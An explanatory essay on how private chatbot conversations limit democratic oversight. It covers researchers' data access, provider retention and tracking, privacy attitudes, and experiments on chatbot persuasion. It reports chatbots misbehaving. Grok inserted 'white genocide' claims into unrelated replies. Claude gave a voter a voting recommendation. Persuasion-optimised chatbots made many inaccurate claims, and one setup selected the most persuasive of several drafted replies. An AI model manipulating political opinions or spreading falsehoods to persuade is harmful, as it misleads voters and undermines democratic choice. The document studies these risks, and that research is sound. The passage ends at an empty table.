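# Private chatbot conversations and democratic oversight: what can be seen from outside, and how researchers could see more

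## How a chatbot conversation differs from a public post

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A user types a prompt, the chatbot generates an answer, and the exchange can continue for a minute or for months. The company that runs the chatbot, called the provider, keeps the text of the conversation as a chat log. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which roughly half of American adults had used a chatbot and about a quarter used one daily.

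Most chatbot use has nothing to do with politics. But enough people now ask chatbots about candidates, laws and the news that researchers and governments want to know what answers they get, and whether the answers change anything. Outsiders could partly answer such questions about social media because much of what people posted was public. A chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the provider.

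### One question, two records

Before California's 2026 primary, a Los Angeles voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot, gave the picture to Claude and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first gave no recommendation. After Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over the city council member Nithya Raman. Outsiders know this because Taylor told a New York Times reporter, whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Had she kept it to herself, the only record would be a chat log in her account and on the provider's systems, and Raman's campaign could not have known about the advice or responded to it.

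Other people ask the same sort of question in public. On the social network X, users can summon Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging it in a post. One user asked which of three presidential candidates a Nigerian voter should choose, Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi or Atiku Abubakar. Grok gave Obi a narrow edge, and a second user replied angrily. A Tinubu supporter who disliked the answer could also reply to it, or send the link to a newspaper. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, found this exchange among 182,707 threads they collected from seven months of 2025. Each post came with its time, language and counts of likes, reposts and replies, so they could establish that Nigerian politics was among the most common subjects and that Grok's replies averaged about 39 likes, compared with 55 for human replies in the same threads.

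Claude's answer to Taylor has no such link unless she chooses to make one, and it has no audience, reply count or share count. On a social network, a false claim that reaches a million people usually does so as one post or a few hundred copies, each with counts that a journalist can sort by. A chatbot could give a million people the same false claim, each in slightly different words, and nothing on any one user's screen would show that the error had happened more than once.

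Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers. Chatbots vary their wording from one run to the next, and several now store facts about their users. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks from invented people of differing politics, without stating anyone's politics. Its answers to political questions differed between these personas, and even when the answers covered the same topics, their reasoning and vocabulary varied. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that chatbots give to personas from different demographic groups. On border security, answers from the Chinese model Qwen-3-Max fell into two clusters, one opening with facts about enforcement and the other with geography. The average age was 39 for personas in the enforcement cluster and 21 for those in the geography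 cluster.

These are differences of emphasis, and they do not show that anybody received falsehoods or that the chatbots lean in a consistent direction. Researchers studying election answers told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias. Even if the variation turns out to be harmless, it matters for oversight because a screenshot of a chatbot answer is evidence only of what one person received on one occasion, whereas everyone who opens a public post sees the same text.

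### Why the setting is private

Chatbot conversations are private partly because of how companies build the product. A chatbot window is designed for one user, and publishing anything from it takes an extra step. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that even on social networks, most assistants, such as Meta AI on Instagram, talk to users in private, and it treats Grok's public replies as a structurally different case.

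Chatbot conversations also differ from public posts in what people type. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) lists health symptoms, legal strategies, money worries, relationship crises and moments of acute distress, which people confide to systems that feel private but lack "anything resembling professional secrecy". In *Digital Dirty Laundry*, the philosopher Tori Cotton (2026) explains this candour by comparing the chatbot to a domestic servant in front of whom the family speaks freely because they think the servant does not count. People assume the program cannot judge them and that nothing will follow from what they say. The same account may well contain a question about a ballot and another about a divorce, and publishing chat logs wholesale would clearly harm the people who wrote them.

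The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats text that relates to an identifiable person as personal data, so a provider needs a legal ground to share it with anyone. The regulation also gives users a right to take their own data elsewhere. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics recommended this right as a basis for research with consenting users in its *Comments on Ofcom’s Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* (2025).

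Chat logs also have commercial value because providers can use them to learn what customers want, find where the product fails and train later models. Companies have little reason to share the logs with people who may publish something unflattering. Their terms of service do not help much either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five providers and found restrictions that were detailed in places and vague in others, so researchers often have to guess whether a study is allowed.

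Researchers can get the consent they need more easily for chat logs than for social media data. A person's Facebook data is full of other people's posts, and one user cannot consent for a whole network of friends. Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, argues in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* (2025) that a chat log involves only the user, so a researcher needs only that user's permission. This claim goes a little far, since a user who confides a relationship crisis also reveals facts about a partner who agreed to nothing. The comparison with social media still seems right.

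### What researchers got from public posts, and how they lost much of it

Much of what outsiders know about social media came through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one program request data in bulk from another. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, date the period of good data access from about 2010, when many platforms voluntarily opened APIs. Twitter's was free, and researchers wrote thousands of papers with its data, according to the literature review *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, let newsrooms and academics follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, though only from pages and groups above a certain size. Where no API existed, researchers could, at some legal risk, scrape a site by running programs that copied what its pages displayed.

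Research on public posts produced findings that anecdotes could not have. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, which holds billions of posts, says its work challenged the belief that many users share fake news. Nieman Lab recounts that when journalists used CrowdTangle data to report on misinformation, Facebook repeatedly objected that the data could be incomplete or misleading. Facebook may sometimes have been right, but it was useful that third parties could look up the posts in dispute.

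Researchers' access began to narrow in 2018, when Facebook restricted its main interface after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. The larger losses began in 2023, when Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought and would rename X, ended free access. Mimizuka and colleagues put the new prices at $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 a month for a million, and NYU's centre reported a price of $42,000 a month for 50 million. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had. Reddit brought in similar restrictions. Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reported that researchers and journalists had pleaded with Meta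 to keep it. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application.

Developers train the language models behind chatbots on enormous quantities of text, which made users' posts more valuable. Mimizuka and colleagues name this as one reason platforms grew more cautious about giving those posts away.

The EU has tried to reverse the trend with its Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to public data. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services covered by these stricter rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Experience with social media suggests that a legal right to data does not immediately give researchers data they can use. When Mimizuka and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers, most of those who had applied to platforms under the DSA had received no reply or been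 refused.

Approved researchers do not see everything either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, set up accounts for fictional users interested in politics, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts in the companies' official research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as was up to 83% of the accompanying information. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 data fields, while Meta's research interface offered 100. Both companies have since revised what they count as public several times, so these shares may have changed.

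The Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included poor access for researchers. In July 2026, it approved the company's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The US government has joined Musk's effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Where the contrast is too simple

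Much of online politics was already hidden from public view before chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. On social media, only the people an advertisement targeted could see it. Personalised feeds posed a similar problem, since a researcher could collect every public post about an election without knowing who had seen which. Even basic proportions came from the companies. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, written by a former adviser to Facebook executives, recalls that they liked to say political content made up about 6% of what users saw.

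Some chatbot answers are public. Bobek and colleagues gathered 169,137 pairs of prompts and Grok replies from X in the spring of 2025. About 80% of the prompts were replies within existing threads, 38% of the exchanges touched on politics, and 77% of the users prompted Grok only once. Researchers can also compare Grok's public answers with other corrections, such as X's Community Notes, which volunteers write and X displays if raters with differing views find them helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, but X displayed one on only 3.3%. Grok had answered 30,390 queries about the same posts, about thirty for every post with a visible note. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for people who check claims privately with ChatGPT.

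Grok on X is also a poor stand-in for private chatbot use. People who tag a chatbot in the middle of an argument have an audience and often want to win. Migliarini and colleagues found that contested political and social subjects dominated the threads they studied, rather than the technical and creative requests typical of private logs. Chatbots and social networks therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. Social networks had private messages too, but they had so many public posts that researchers could learn a lot from those alone. For most chatbots, very little conversation is public.

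### What democratic oversight requires

Democratic oversight here means that lawmakers, regulators, courts, journalists and independent researchers can see what a powerful service does and respond. For this to happen, someone outside the company has to notice a problem, someone has to measure its size, and the people affected have to be able to answer it in public.

A chatbot's faults are easier to notice when its replies are public. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into exchanges about baseball and sinus treatments, and anyone could read the replies on X (recalled in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). In a private conversation, the user has to find the answer odd and then tell someone. A crude fault will probably come out this way, but a slight, plausible slant in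 one direction might not, because each user sees only their own conversation and has nothing to compare it with.

It is harder to measure how often chatbots give bad answers, because a hundred alarming screenshots could appear whether there were a hundred bad answers or ten million. NYU's centre warned about social media that without data, "legislators risk operating in the dark". They can ignore a common fault or legislate against a rare one.

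Chris Johnson, an Atlanta voter in the same Philadelphia Inquirer story as Taylor, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's Republican primary for governor was the most libertarian. It suggested Brad Raffensperger, though Johnson was not sure that everything in the answer was correct. If a newspaper columnist had written the same thing, Raffensperger's rivals could have replied in public the next morning. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, makes the argument in general terms: societies often rely on public outcry and the press to expose campaigns that spread falsehoods, but neither can expose a message that only one person ever sees. Lachman goes too far in saying that no trace remains, because the provider, whose conduct is in question, normally has the log for at least a while.

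### How often, how faulty, how much effect

Arguments about chatbot influence often go wrong by taking one number for the whole. Marsh, who has studied chatbots' answers about German elections, points out that a harmful answer matters little if no real person would ever type the prompt that produces it, while a prompt that goes wrong one time in a hundred may be a serious risk if millions of people use it. Adding the effect on the person who reads the answer gives a simple formula:

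**Total effect = sum, over all kinds of prompt, of N × p × e**

N is the number of times people ask that kind of question over some period. The fault rate, p, is the share of answers with the fault under study, such as a wrong polling date or a slanted summary. The average effect of one such answer on the person who gets it is e, measured in a unit that suits the outcome, such as points on an opinion scale. The sum only makes sense for one outcome at a time, because effects on different outcomes, such as lost votes and lost sleep, can't be added together.

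The damage a chatbot's faulty answers do depends on how often people ask the question, how often the answer is faulty, and how much effect each faulty answer has. As an invented example, suppose people ask a chatbot 5 million times in a year how to register to vote, and 1% of the answers contain an error, which makes 50,000 faulty answers. Suppose they also ask a peculiar question about a conspiracy theory 200 times, and half the answers are faulty, which makes 100. A researcher who tested both prompts would report fault rates of 1% and 50%, and a newspaper would very likely lead with the second. Yet the first fault produces 500 times as many bad answers, so the second does equal damage only if each faulty answer has 500 times the effect. That is quite possible for some faults, since an answer that encourages a suicidal person to act may do more harm than a great many answers that give the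 wrong office hours.

Exposure is N × p, the number of times people received a faulty answer. Prevalence is the share of all conversations in which the fault occurs. If the invented chatbot handled a billion conversations that year, 50,000 faulty answers would be a prevalence of 0.005%. A company could truthfully call the fault vanishingly rare while a critic reported, also truthfully, that the chatbot had given 50,000 misinformed answers about voting.

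Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot changes people's views when researchers don't fix how often a subject comes up. In one group, a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. In another, the chatbot argued against participants' views whenever the subject came up naturally during eight weeks of ordinary use. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, four in ten participants never encountered it, and the group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations.

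Rarity explains only part of that gap. If a passing remark were as persuasive as a full conversation, reaching six in ten people should have produced a shift of about 0.2, but the estimate for those the argument did reach was 0.068. So e applies to a particular kind of answer, and multiplying the effect of a long argument by the number of passing mentions gives far too high a figure.

An average can mislead in other ways. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps one user reflect on a worry and encourages another to keep seeking reassurance. If such effects cancel out, the average effect, e, is close to zero even though some users are worse off. The fault rate is also an average, and where answers depend on what the chatbot has stored about a user, a researcher using a new account may measure a rate that few real users experience.

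Still, outsiders can often estimate p with a prompt audit, which means putting prepared questions to a chatbot and grading the answers. Marsh considers the barriers to such work relatively low. Outsiders can sometimes estimate e with experiments like the one on basic income, but they rarely know N. Providers mostly publish shares, which depend heavily on definitions. Using data released by Anthropic, Free Systems found politics in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Velez and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure of 5.75% for late September, under a wider definition that included public policy and social issues, and about 0.01% for requests for a voting recommendation. Calculating N from any of these shares also requires the total number of conversations.

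Companies occasionally share prompt counts with researchers. For a study of Germany's regional elections in 2024, Marsh and his colleagues asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often certain election terms appeared in prompts to their chatbots. They had no legal claim to the data at the time and relied on the companies' goodwill. Microsoft gave them some monthly figures for specific keywords, which rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 prompts per state in August to more than 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. The researchers could not refine their request after seeing the figures, and they never learned what people had asked.

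## Who can read a chatbot conversation

The public cannot read a private chatbot conversation, but the company that runs the chatbot can. Microsoft, for example, could count election prompts for Marsh and his colleagues because it had the prompts. Depending on the provider and the user's settings, some of a conversation's text may also reach contractors, advertising companies, police and courts.

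### After the user presses send

The user's prompt goes to the provider's servers, where software combines it with the earlier turns of the conversation and anything the chatbot has stored about the user. The language model generates its answer from this combined text, so an ordinary chatbot needs the text in readable form. The provider then saves the exchange, partly so that the user can return to it.

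Christakis compared the privacy policies, help pages and on-screen warnings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, as they stood in February 2026, to find out what providers may do with the saved text. He covered consumer accounts held by adults and did not check what happens inside the companies. His findings therefore describe what providers allow themselves to do, which may be much more than they usually do.

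Some of the reading is automatic. Anthropic runs specially trained versions of Claude, called classifiers, that scan conversations in real time for signs of abuse. It also summarizes conversations across an account to catch activity that a single exchange would not reveal, such as an automated influence operation. Anthropic can keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

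All five companies also reserve the right to let people read conversations, typically for safety work or to improve the product. Google is the most candid about this, and on its Gemini privacy page it asks users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a reviewer reads it. Anthropic does something similar, though a conversation full of names and family details may still identify its author. Users normally can't find out whether anyone has read a particular chat.

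Most providers train later models on customers' conversations unless the customer objects. Anthropic began doing so in September 2025. Christakis concludes that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, although he is more cautious about DeepSeek in his own comparison.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | Catch in opting out | Stated storage of reviewed or flagged chats |
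|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training | No separate period |
| Gemini | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turning the setting off also stops Gemini saving the chat history | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Claude | Yes | Anthropic may still use flagged chats to improve its safety models | Up to two years |
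| Grok | Yes | Same as ChatGPT | No separate period |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it, default unclear | Policy grants an opt-out without clear instructions | No clear period |

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for six American developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All six appeared to train on chats by default, some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. Opting out affects only future training, because a company cannot reliably remove a conversation's influence from a model it has already trained.

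Training a model on users' conversations creates a small risk that it will repeat one user's words to another. Researchers have got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel, so models can memorise text. A stranger's chat is harder to extract because an outsider doesn't have its opening words to start from, as they would with a novel. Christakis found few documented cases of chatbots disclosing identifiable private conversations from their training data.

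All five providers promise not to sell conversations, but they share data with cloud hosts, analytics services, customer-support systems and outside reviewers, usually under contracts that limit what the recipients may do with it. Christakis objects in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that users cannot tell who these recipients are or how long they have access. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. By default, OpenAI can use a person's past chats and stored memories to choose the ads, though it does not place them near conversations about health or politics.

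The law can also compel providers to disclose conversations. In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give twenty million conversations to its opponents in a copyright case, as Christakis describes in the second part of his study. Governments can demand chat logs with subpoenas and warrants, and a request to preserve data can override a user's decision to delete a conversation. Providers also decide for themselves when to report an alarming conversation to the police, and the public knows almost nothing about their criteria or how often they get it wrong.

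### Trackers on chatbot websites

Chatbot websites, like most commercial websites, often contain software from other companies that measures traffic or supports advertising. Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, tested what this software collects. They opened new accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded everything the browser sent until the chatbot finished answering. Then they searched the recordings for the prompt, the title and web address of the chat, and the test user's name and email address, including encoded versions.

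Seventeen of the 20 chatbots, all except Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen chatbots passed on the conversation's web address or an identifier, which labels a chat but doesn't reveal its contents unless the recipient can open the link. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records visits to a website so its owner can replay them. Their privacy policies listed some recipients of user data but not Clarity.

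Some chatbots offer private or temporary modes, in which Jazlan and colleagues found no conversation content or user identity going to outside companies. They counted 13 pairings of a chatbot with an outside web domain in these modes, compared with 178 in normal use. Part of the difference arises because the 178 includes chatbots that have no private mode.

The test used a single prompt, left out phone apps, and ran in Chrome, which blocks fewer trackers than Safari or Firefox. Testing with a single prompt misses a lot. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 built for education, health or legal questions. They held two conversations with each chatbot and switched back and forth between them. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. ChatGPT sent titles,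 although Jazlan and colleagues had found no readable content leaving it.

The titles seem to leak mostly by accident. Many chatbots use a short summary of the user's request as the title of the web page. Tracking software routinely collects page titles, which does little harm when the page is a news story. On AI Lawyer, a legal chatbot, the software sent the conversation's title and the user's email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Some health chatbots passed on the researchers' test prompt about anxiety and poor sleep word for word.

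These studies recorded the data that left the browser. They could not show what recipients did with it or detect anything that providers passed on from their own servers. Still, an advertising company sometimes receives the subject of a conversation together with the name of the person who had it, which is far more than election researchers have obtained.

### What users accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents considered chats more sensitive than emails or social media posts, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. They tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health, 19% about politics and 13% about legal problems.

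The researchers then gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented to this or at least knew about it, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether software had removed personal information. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

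Only consent or knowledge, anonymity and the removal of personal information made a detectable difference to how acceptable people found access to the conversations. They found access by a university researcher no more acceptable than access by an insurance company or a government agency, and studying the risks of AI no more acceptable than personalising advertisements. These findings count against researchers' tendency to assume that the public will trust them more than it trusts advertisers.

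The safeguards did not persuade people either. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, below the neutral point of 50. In the statistical model, a scenario with advance consent, anonymous conversations and no personal information scored about 41, and removing all three safeguards lowered the score to about 34. Collecting data without users' knowledge lowered the score most, while telling them about it scored almost as well as asking first.

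I would not conclude from this that users are indifferent to who gets their data. 

Answers did vary when the survey asked directly about particular uses. Participants leaned towards letting a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (63 out of 100) and firmly against using that history to moderate their social media (33). The scenarios may have given participants too much to weigh, with seven changing details in each of 30 similar paragraphs. They were also hypothetical, and the sample had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the American population.

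### The case for leaving conversations unobserved

People sometimes need to ask questions in private. A woman who thinks she may be pregnant, an immigrant unsure of his legal status and a voter curious about an unpopular party all have reason to hold back if a stranger might read what they type. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to leave out important details and others to reveal too much. Nobody has established how many users do either. A person who hides a symptom will probably get worse advice. Research access could add to the problem even if every researcher behaved well, because users would know that one more group might be reading.

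The state is a more serious worry. Christakis describes a possible "reverse-prompt warrant", with which police would ask a provider to identify everyone who had entered a given prompt. An archive of conversations about elections, built to study misinformation, could also reveal who asked what about which party. If a university or regulator held a copy, police could demand it from them too, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. A government that approves researchers might approve its friends, and a later government would inherit whatever the earlier one had collected.

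These are good reasons not to hand over identifiable chat logs, but weaker reasons not to publish totals. A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot gives the wrong polling date does not need to know who asked. Providers already scan conversations, summarise accounts and let staff read some chats, so shutting researchers out hides nothing from the provider and leaves it as the only judge of its own product. The practical dispute is over what aggregate information others may see.

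Such aggregate output, meaning counts and descriptions of groups of conversations without the conversations themselves, still carries some risk. A count of abortion questions from a very small town might point to one person, and a person or program has to examine the conversations to produce the count. Providers can reduce both risks, but the fact that a company already reads people's chats is also a weak argument for more reading, since one could just as well ask the company to read less.

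### Sealed chats and what they would hide

Christakis proposes a similar arrangement called Sealed Mode. A provider would offer a clearly labelled entrance for sensitive subjects, beginning with health. It would not train on these conversations, use them for advertising or pick them at random for human review. It would delete them quickly and log every time staff accessed them. The chatbot could remember a user's medicines and allergies, but only inside the sealed area, and the user could delete that profile at any time. Existing temporary chats mainly keep a conversation out of the user's history and out of training, and providers rarely promise much about staff access to them.

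One objection is that people planning crimes would use a sealed chatbot too. Christakis would have it refuse subjects other than health, and would keep narrow automated checks, such as one for imminent threats of suicide, with human review in exceptional cases. This seems workable for health but would be harder for politics or law, where the line between a sensitive question and a harmful request is less clear.

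Sealed Mode could rest on company rules alone, but Christakis also wants technical barriers. A provider could encrypt stored chats on the user's own device, or process them inside secure hardware that even its operator cannot see into. Apple introduced a system using the second approach for its AI features in 2024. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' conversations with its chatbot, according to Christakis, who calls it the first mass-market example. He acknowledges that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it is unable to see the conversation.

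If the provider could not read users' conversations, researchers could still run prompt audits, experiments and surveys, because they supply the prompts or recruit the participants themselves. Data donation, in which users hand over their own chat logs, would still work if the app let users keep a copy. But the provider could not report what the conversations were about, give them to a court or make them available to researchers with a legal right to data. Like outsiders today, it would not know how often people ask a given question.

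A milder Sealed Mode, in which the provider kept readable text for a short time, would make more research possible. But the protections Christakis lists include exceptions for safety and not for outside research, so one would have to be added.

Partial sealing would also make the remaining logs less representative. If the most anxious users moved their health questions into a sealed area, researchers studying the ordinary logs would find fewer troubling health conversations, whether or not people were having fewer of them. This is selection bias, an error that occurs when the conversations available for study differ systematically from all conversations.

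Secure hardware might get around some of these problems. In principle, a program running inside it could sort conversations by subject, count them and release only the totals, and outside experts could check the program beforehand. Researchers would have to choose their categories in advance, and they could not go back to the text if a number looked wrong.

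## Experiments on whether chatbots change opinions

To test whether a chatbot changes people's minds, researchers first ask participants how much they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to one of two groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. The other, the control group, typically talks to a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask a third time weeks or months later.

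Researchers randomly assign people to talk with the persuasive chatbot or to a control group, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. If the first group averages 62 afterward and the control group averages 53, researchers report an effect of 9 points. This does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 29 is still opposed.

### Why facts persuade, including false ones

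Two large studies of this kind appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Leading commercial models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model.

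The researchers then looked for what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point on average, even though much of the public worry is about personalised propaganda. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Of the eight persuasion strategies they tried, giving the user plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

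Extra training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the largest predicted shift. With this addition, a small model that anyone can download shifted opinions by 9 points instead of about 6, as much as a 2024 version of GPT-4o did.

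Chatbots that made more factual claims tended to persuade more, but their claims also tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. When told to argue from information, a newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Under those settings, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation across the study contained fewer than six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

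The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of pushing chatbots to give more facts. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use information. David Rand, who co-wrote both December papers, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs ever more facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

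*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The chatbots beat the debaters by 4.6 points. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the chatbots produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it was as persuasive as the debaters, who had by then been coached.

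Participants in that study could hardly tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether the participant thought the other side had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

### Voters and candidates

In a Nature study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Participants knew that the bot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). After three rounds of messages, the average effect on warmth towards a candidate was 2 to 3 points, according to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). They put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point,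 but that figure is for vote choice, so the two are not directly comparable.

The bots had the most effect on people who opposed the candidate the bot supported. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News reports a larger shift among the Harris voters, but Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) agrees with Waldron about the Trump voters.

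Lin and colleagues found much larger effects elsewhere. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. One plausible reason is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, while few people have a settled view on psychedelics.

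Rand said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the bots mostly made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own candidate.

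Here too, the bots became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. Most of the bots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more claims that were inaccurate, despite instructions to stay factual. Vargiu and Nai suspect the cause is an imbalance in what the models "know". Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the study's senior authors, compared the result with earlier findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information.

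### What a changed mind costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate what a campaign would pay to change people's opinions with chatbots. Their paper later appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science, and Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes the published version.

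In the first experiment, 5,150 people each did one of four activities. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher gave personal reasons for supporting a more open immigration policy. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that either posed as a human or identified itself as an AI. The control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and both chatbots changed opinions, and the researchers found no difference between their effects, either immediately afterwards or five weeks later. A second experiment on three other issues gave similar results, though the human may have been slightly more persuasive.

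This seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots beat elite debaters. One possible explanation is that the debaters had to type. A recorded speaker can say several hundred words in three minutes, which removes most of the chatbot's speed advantage. Chen and colleagues also used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But other evidence suggests that conversation does not always help. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation added about 3 points, a gain small enough that a study with far fewer participants could miss it.

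The cost of a persuaded voter is what the campaign spends on getting people to watch or chat, divided by the number who change their minds as a result. To take invented figures, if it costs $2 to get one person into a conversation and one conversation in 25 changes a mind, each changed mind costs $50. Using simulations based on real campaign costs, Chen and colleagues estimated $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. (Their 2025 draft had $74 as the upper figure.)

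The researchers still concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies. A campaign with more money can buy extra advertising more easily than extra chatbot conversations.

### How much of the effect lasts

People may change their answer on a survey and have changed it back by the next month. Several teams contacted their participants again:

| Experiment | Time until second survey | Share of effect remaining |
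|---|---|---|
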